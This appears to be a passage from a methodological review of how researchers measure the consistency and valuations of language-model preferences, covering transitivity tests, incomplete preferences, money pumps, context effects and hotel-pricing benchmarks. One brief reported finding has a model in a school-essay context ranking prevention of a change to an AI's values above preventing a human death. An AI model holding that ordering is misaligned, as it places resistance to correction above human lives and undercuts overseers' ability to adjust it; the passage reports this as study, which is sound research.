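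The two corrections have opposite effects on the conclusions. In the prediction test, a significant result is evidence of order because it means the ladder affects the model's choices, so correction makes the model look less orderly. In a loop test, a significant result is evidence of inconsistency, so a stricter threshold makes the model look more consistent. Researchers therefore can't establish consistency by relying on a correction that makes failures harder to find.

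### Why more data can raise the failure rate

Ford and colleagues observe that, with enough repeated calls, a test will detect a disagreement too small to matter in practice. Suppose a direct answer truly differs by $5 from the sum of two steps, and each answer has a standard deviation of $20. The residual combines three averages, so with n answers to each question its standard error is 20 × √(3/n).

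| Answers per question | Standard error | Chance of rejecting consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $8.94 | 9% |
| 150 | $2.83 | 42% |
| 1,500 | $0.89 | Almost 100% |

The model's inconsistency is $5 in every row. Rejection rates from studies with different numbers of trials therefore cannot be compared directly, although the estimated sizes of the residuals and their uncertainties can be.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* provides a real example of a tiny but significant effect. The researchers measured how far choice probabilities fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. For a triad in ranked order, the shortfall is

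max(max(P(A,B), P(B,C)) − P(A,C), 0).

A yes-or-no test fails both a triad with probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 and one with probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, but the shortfall is 0.30 in the first and only 0.05 in the second.

Since noise alone produces some shortfall, they also simulated a consistent chooser. They scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a non-decreasing curve that relates the gap between two items' scores to the probability of choosing one over the other. From this curve they drew 1,000 artificial data sets with the same number of answers per pair as the real data. They then subtracted the simulated average shortfall from the observed one to get the excess, separately for each of eight combinations of prompt and order.

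The excess was significant in every case, but its size varied widely. For moral dilemmas, the median excess was 0.092 with OLMo 3 7B and 0.026 with GPT-OSS 20B. When Qwen 3.6 35B compared city populations, it was 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. The simulated chooser has equal noise for every item, so a model with a single stable ranking can still have an excess if some items are noisier than others.

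### Measuring the size of an inconsistency

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, revised August 2026) proposes penalties that are zero when some rational objective can explain a model's answers and that grow with the size of the violation. It applies them to stated probabilities and to purchases within a budget.

For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, a bettor can stake half a unit against each and gain 0.05 whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.05. If the model instead gave no rain a probability of 0.4, the penalty would be zero.

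For purchases, the penalty is based on how much the researcher must shrink the budgets to remove every contradiction. Suppose a model bought one basket when a second cost 5% less, and on another day bought the second when the first cost 20% less. The purchases contradict each other because each implies a preference for the basket bought over the other. Shrinking the budgets by 5% puts the second basket just out of reach on the first day, which removes the contradiction, so the penalty is 0.05.

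Andrews acknowledges that this measure can be zero despite a violation if a rejected basket cost the same as the chosen one, and he suggests drawing prices at random to avoid such ties. Money pump indices, which measure how much an adversary could extract, are positive whenever there is a violation but can jump after a tiny change in the choices. Andrews cites work in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on the budget measure, but the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the test had less power to detect contradictions.

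Neither penalty applies directly to forced choices over a stake series. For exchange rates, a similar measure is the share of goods lost in one trip around a loop. For a chain residual r, this share is 1 − e^(−|r|). The trader who starts with fifty kettles and ends with twenty has a residual of 0.92 and loses 60% of them. Like the penalties in *Revealed Rationality*, this measure is zero for a consistent chooser.

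### What a report should state

A baseline puts a failure rate in context. Against the gradual chooser that passes the strict test 19% of the time, a model that scored 15% would have only four percentage points of failures beyond those that noise explains, not an inconsistency rate of 85%. Readers can interpret a violation rate if the report gives:

- the unit of count, how many units there are, and the rate that random answers would produce;
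- the number of distinct prompts and of repeats, the temperature, and whether the probabilities come from sampled answers or from the model's scores;
- the results for each presentation order as well as the combined result;
- the rule for counting a reversal, and the typical size of the reversals;
- the number of series that are constant, run in the wrong direction or never switch;
- every exclusion and its reason, with the rate before and after;
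- the number of tests, any correction, and how the uncertainty estimate handles shared data;
- a simulated baseline for a consistent but noisy chooser, which the researcher can obtain by fitting the closest never-falling curve to each series, drawing the same number of answers from it and scoring them in the same way.

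## Whether a switch point can be treated as a stable valuation

A violation rate shows how often a model's answers break a rule, but not why. The cause determines whether the switch point can be treated as a stable valuation. More trials will improve the estimated exchange rate if noise produced the reversals, but if the model has no settled way to compare a car with ten bicycles, they will only measure an arbitrary answer more precisely.

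### Four explanations for the same answers

Suppose a model chooses a car over nine bicycles, ten bicycles over the car, the car over twelve bicycles, and the bicycles whenever there are sixteen or more.

The model may have a stable utility that noise partly hides. Fitted utilities predict most of GPT-4o's held-out choices. In the portfolio experiments, the models were least reliable when two options were about equally good, which is where noise should affect choices most. If so, ten and twelve are both close to the true switch point.

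The model's preferences may instead be incomplete. When one option is between ten and fifteen bicycles, for example, the model might neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. It must still answer the prompt, so something irrelevant determines its choice. Incomplete preferences are most plausible for goods that share no obvious scale, such as religious freedom and economic growth.

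Alternatively, the model may have no standing preference and may construct one from each prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that models learn from sources with very different values, so they won't necessarily express a single perspective across contexts. If each prompt draws on a different part of that mixture, the model could firmly choose one option at ten bicycles and just as firmly choose the other at twelve.

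Finally, a model might apply a calculation such as expected value. Arithmetic would then make its answers very regular, but they would reveal little about what the model values. This explains regular answers about gambles better than it explains the series above, where the prompt gives no figure for converting bicycles into cars.

| Explanation | Effect of repeating the same prompt | Effect of rewording it | Evidence against |
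|---|---|---|---|
| Stable utility with noise | Reversals become rarer | Rates average out to one value | A gap that stays as large after many trials and wordings |
| Incomplete preferences | Arbitrary answers may simply recur | Answers scatter within a band of stakes | A small improvement reliably decides the choice |
| Preference constructed for each prompt | The violation persists | The rate follows features of the prompt | A rate from one kind of prompt predicts choices in very different ones |
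| Calculation | The switch point stays the same | The switch point stays the same if the figures do | The switch point moves when the goods change but the figures do not |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. For instance, a model could calculate when choosing between gambles but have no settled preference between two moral goods.

### Incomplete preferences and small improvements

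*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. It seems reasonable for this person to judge neither career at least as good as the other. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that they are not merely indifferent between the two.

Someone torn between a law career and a clarinet career doesn't prefer either one, but they aren't indifferent between them. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would make them prefer law, because the better-paid law career is better than the original, which they would value exactly as much as the clarinet career. But a small raise doesn't settle the choice for them, so their preferences are incomplete.

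*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes the same structure with four items, A, A+, B and B+. Hare has no preference between A and B. He prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but still has no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B+. He calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening.

In the stake series, the model prefers twelve bicycles to ten but has no preference between the car and either number of bicycles. When the prompt forces a choice, the model picks ten bicycles over the car and the car over twelve bicycles. These choices form a cycle with its choice of twelve bicycles over ten, but only that last choice expresses a preference. The other two are arbitrary, so the model need not have cyclic preferences. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, similarly argues that the link between what an agent prefers and what it may rationally choose is less direct than people usually assume.

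The ladder test by Ajayi and colleagues treats a choice of A over B as a preference. This is a problem because a forced choice looks the same whether or not there is a preference. In Hare's example, there is no initial preference between A and B, so improving A does not guarantee that it will be preferred.

A researcher can distinguish a noisy but stable utility from incomplete preferences by improving each option in turn. Suppose a model with a noisy but stable utility is indifferent between twelve bicycles and a car, and its log odds of choosing the bicycles rise by 0.25 with each additional one. It will choose fourteen bicycles over the car in 62% of trials and ten in 38%. With 200 independent trials at each number, that difference is about five standard errors. If preferences are incomplete, neither change should have a consistent effect within the band of quantities that the model cannot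 rank against the car. The researcher also needs to find the edges of this band, because a utility that rises very slowly with quantity would produce similar results over a short range.

Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in a set of moral dilemmas, and treats how often models choose these answers as a sign of indeterminacy. A low rate would not show that preferences are complete, though, since models may give a definite answer where none is justified. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of someone's preferences and asked them to compare bundles whose ranking the list did not determine. In one follow-up, the two models tested almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had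 a definite answer. The questions were about preferences stated in the prompt, not the models' own, but the results suggest that models seldom use such an option even when they should.

### Testing the explanations

Ajayi and colleagues take two of their results as evidence against noise. First, most answers were decisive but still reversed from one step of a ladder to another. Second, the failures were concentrated in a few subjects, and the researchers argue that noise would be spread evenly.

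Neither argument is conclusive. Noise reverses choices most often when the options are close in value, so the reversals it causes would be unevenly spread if some subjects contained more close comparisons. At temperature zero, a model that assigns one option a probability of 0.51 chooses it every time, just as it would at 0.99, so a model that answers consistently may still be nearly indifferent.

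Since sampling adds little randomness at that setting, the reversals must come from differences between prompts. The wording may change the outcome of a close decision, or it may change the preference itself. The probabilities the models assign to each option would help distinguish these explanations. A change from 0.51 to 0.49 would suggest near-indifference, while a change from 0.95 to 0.05 would be hard to reconcile with a stable utility.

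Incomplete preferences explain the results at least as well. The models nearly always ranked two versions of the same statement correctly, and their answers became erratic only when they compared those versions with something else. Hare's example would produce the same pattern under forced choice. Rewording all three comparisons in a suspected cycle would be a good test. The cycle is probably a real cycle of preferences if all three choices stay the same across dozens of rewordings, but probably not if the models still prefer the same version while their choices against the outside statement vary.

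The loop tests by Ford and colleagues are stronger evidence against simple noise. They divide each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best single utility + persistent discrepancy + noise.

Repeated calls average out the noise but leave the persistent discrepancy. All six models had discrepancies too large for noise to explain. Each type of question had only one wording, so the discrepancies might average out over several wordings.

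Incomplete preferences could produce such discrepancies too. Suppose any price from $400 to $500 for a hotel room would be equally defensible given the user's description. A model might consistently give $420 when asked for a maximum price, while its choices between two rooms imply $480. More calls would make both averages more precise but would not close the $60 gap. The answers would agree if the model valued each hotel star at a fixed number of dollars and used that number in both kinds of question.

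Calculation best explains many of the newer models' choices between gambles, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the stability of these choices may not reflect any deep attitude to risk. If the models are only comparing averages, changing who receives the payoff should make no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's switch point in the token game was 9.50 whether the tokens went to itself, a human or another AI, and telling it that tokens would bring extra computing power did not change its behaviour either. Kimi K3's switch point, however, fell from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a human, so it is evidently doing more than comparing averages.

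A switch point measured with small sums does not show what a model would do with large ones. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, would accept a sure amount about 8% below the average when the gamble was worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10% below the average at $10 and 24% below it at $10 million.

Answers are less stable when the prompt leaves the goal open, and Mikaelson and colleagues propose that this is because models then decide afresh in each response what to aim for. Rewording moved the switch point by 0.15 to 0.24 on their normalised scale in three such scenarios, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 in three where a low outcome triggered a stated disaster. This supports the idea that models construct preferences, but mainly for prompts that leave the goal open.

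### Money pumps

The money-pump argument aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational because they can lead someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example with three job contracts:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000

An academic holds contract A but prefers C because it pays much more. They prefer B to C because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. The academic swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The dean can then repeat the cycle.

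The academic loses money only because they will pay at least a little for an option they prefer, keep the same preferences throughout, and treat each offer as if it were the last. Someone who knew the whole sequence could reason backwards and see that after accepting B they would pay to return to A. Accepting B would therefore leave them with A and less money, which is worse than keeping C, so they would stop at C.

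This reply works against the standard pump but not against every version. Suppose the academic has A and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping once one is accepted. The first is to end the negotiation for a fee, leaving the academic with A. The second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. The academic would accept the third offer, so the second is really a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first is then a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, they pay it, though refusing all three offers would have left them with A for free. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) defends a pump that works against agents with foresight on weaker assumptions than earlier versions.

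An academic might resolve at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. This means giving weight to a past plan when making a later choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this on the grounds that only the options still available should matter. The academic might also say that getting A after a needless payment is a different and worse outcome than getting A with the same amount of money in other circumstances. Gustafsson replies that without limits on such distinctions, any sequence of choices could count as rational.

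Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are rationally permissible, but works if it is merely indeterminate which option a person prefers. A model with no preference between a car and either twelve or fourteen bicycles might swap fourteen bicycles for the car, then swap the car for twelve, losing two bicycles without having cyclic preferences. But nothing requires it to make both swaps, and Bradley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

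In a typical forced-choice experiment, the model owns nothing, pays nothing and has no memory of earlier questions. To show that it would lose money, a researcher would have to give it an endowment, describe the possible offers in advance and let it make binding trades. Its preferences would also have to stay constant from one trade to the next. That is doubtful if they depend on the prompt, because each new prompt would include the record of past trades.

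The foresight reply does not apply to every deployed model. If a company starts a new session for each purchase and passes on no history, the model treats every offer as if it were the last. Someone who found a cycle in its choices could exploit that cycle, and the model's reasoning about future trades would not prevent this.

### Consistent answers that change with context

A model could pass both consistency checks and still have no single exchange rate. Suppose that when asked a bare question, it treats a car as worth 10 bicycles, a bicycle as worth 5 kettles, and a car as worth 50 kettles. When it is writing a news article, the rates become 20, 4 and 80. In each context, the first two rates multiply to give the third, and every series of choices could have one clean switch. The checks would not reveal that the rates differ between contexts because each check uses answers from a single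 context.

Trhlik and colleagues measured differences of this kind in five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between outcomes while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or in response to a bare question, and could reason briefly before choosing. The fifty outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, world events, AI capabilities and the model's own continuation. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order in all five contexts, making 122,500 choices in total.

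The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. This is good evidence that models don't build their preferences entirely from scratch for each prompt.

The rankings of individual outcomes varied much more. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Qwen's rankings of outcomes about human lives correlated at only 0.42 between its two most different contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

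Exchange rates also varied with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sampling error inflates the ratio of the largest to the smallest of five estimates. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

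Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide the utility of one outcome by that of another. Their rates are therefore ratios of utilities rather than numbers of units, which makes 2.47 easy to misread. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, each tenfold increase in money adds 0.5, and saving a life has a utility of 2. The ratio is 2, but the sum with the same utility as the life is $100 million. If another context raises the life's utility to 2.5, the ratio rises by a quarter, but the equivalent sum rises tenfold to $1 billion. The shift in a rate measured by switch points could therefore be much larger or smaller than 2.47.

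Ordinary rewording does not seem to explain the effect of context. In a related experiment on country rankings with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Asking without a context also gives the model's answers in one particular setting, not a neutral average across contexts. In the experiment on outcomes, the results without a context differed from the rest more than those for any context except Reddit.

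Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences shift between contexts or the model infers that different readers want different choices. A human journalist with stable values could also choose differently for a newspaper and a vlog. Either way, we cannot assume that a rate measured in one context holds in another.

### Hotel valuations in different formats

Even with the same task, the format of the question can change the valuation. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models book rooms from a pool of 179 real New York hotels. Most of the analysis uses choices between two hotels, each presented in both orders. A logistic model estimates how strongly price, review score and other features affect each model's choices. The dollar value of one extra point on a ten-point review scale, at a price of $250 a night, is

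(weight on review score ÷ size of the weight on log price) × $250.

Dividing one weight by the other removes the effect of how decisively the model chooses. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the resulting value ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini.

Kireyev then retested six models in other formats. The table shows the estimated value of one review point for three of them. The standard-format values are re-estimated on the same tasks as the other formats.

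| Format | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description | $70 | $212 | $1,020 |
| Price listed first | $98 | $173 | $1,406 |
| Structured data (JSON) | $43 | $253 | No estimate |
| Booking for a value-conscious client | $215 | $427 | $1,063 |
| Reasoning before answering | $37 | $176 | $147 |

Changes caused by moving the price to the top of the description are more worrying than changes caused by a client's priorities, because only the priorities are a reason to choose differently. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the difference between listing the price first and using structured data is $80, over three times its approximate standard error of $24. The effect of priorities can still be surprising, since "value-conscious" made all six models put more weight on quality relative to price.

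The ranking of the models varied less across formats than the dollar amounts did. Its correlation with the ranking from the standard format was at least 0.89 in the three formats that asked for only a letter, and 0.70 when models reasoned first. The claim that GPT-5.4 Mini puts more weight on reviews than Gemma 2 does is therefore safer than a specific dollar value for either model.

These valuations come from fitted curves, which can hide reversals. With other features held equal, GPT-5.4 Nano chose rooms in the second-cheapest tenth of prices more often than rooms in the cheapest tenth. It may treat a very low price as a sign of poor quality, which would be sensible, but a single dollar value per review point can't describe both that response and its tendency to avoid higher prices.

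### What a study can claim

The strength of a claim should depend on what stays the same when the researcher changes things that ought not to matter.

| Permitted claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | One majority switch in the raw choices, a narrow confidence interval, and little movement across orders, wordings and the contexts the claim covers. A rate between different goods also needs a chain residual close to zero with a narrow interval. |
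| Interval | One switch in each version of the question, with rates that move within known limits |
| Ranking only | The order of outcomes survives, but the rates do not |
| No valuation | Choices do not respond to the stake, or they reverse throughout the series |

GPT-5.6 Sol's sharp switch in the token game justifies a point estimate. The switch point did not move in the most consistent 80% of rewordings, and changing the response format moved it by less than 0.2 tokens. A researcher can therefore report that the model treats an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing as worth about 9.5 tokens. This result does not extend to large sums of money or show that the model values tokens. No published study seems to provide all the evidence needed for a point estimate of an exchange rate between two different goods.

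An interval is more appropriate than a single figure for the value GPT-5.4 Mini places on a hotel review point. The estimates run from $173 to $253, excluding the version with a client. Including the sampling error of each estimate widens the range to $145–$290. The researcher could report that range for ordinary booking prompts and give $427 separately for a value-conscious client. The standard format alone gives a 95% interval of about $179–$245, which understates the uncertainty because it ignores the effect of format. Even the wider range depends on the raw choices not reversing, which fitting the model cannot ensure.

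Trhlik and colleagues' results for world events, such as nuclear war, mass extinction and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, support only a ranking. Only 7% of comparisons of the events' ranks differed significantly across contexts, the lowest share of any domain. But the events' utility relative to that of $1 million varied by a factor of 2.73, the highest of any domain. A study could report which events a model ranks above others, treating the few that change places as unranked, but it should not assign them dollar values.

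Llama 3.2 1B chose the first hotel listed in every task in Kireyev's benchmark, and did so 99.3% of the time even when sampling made its answers more random. A model like this would pass a monotonicity test, but its choices contain no information about the value of a better room. Four other models in the benchmark chose the first option at least 88% of the time, and Kireyev reports no valuation for any of the five.

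Whether Phi-4 Mini's choices support a valuation depends on the format. With structured data, its estimated weight on log price was 0.03 (standard error 0.14, 95% interval about −0.24 to 0.30), so its choices showed no clear response to price. At the lower end of that interval, ignoring uncertainty in the review weight, a review point would be worth about $1,180, and the value grows without limit as the weight approaches zero. A researcher should report no valuation for that format, even though the same model's choices yield an estimate of $147 (standard error $20) when it reasons first.
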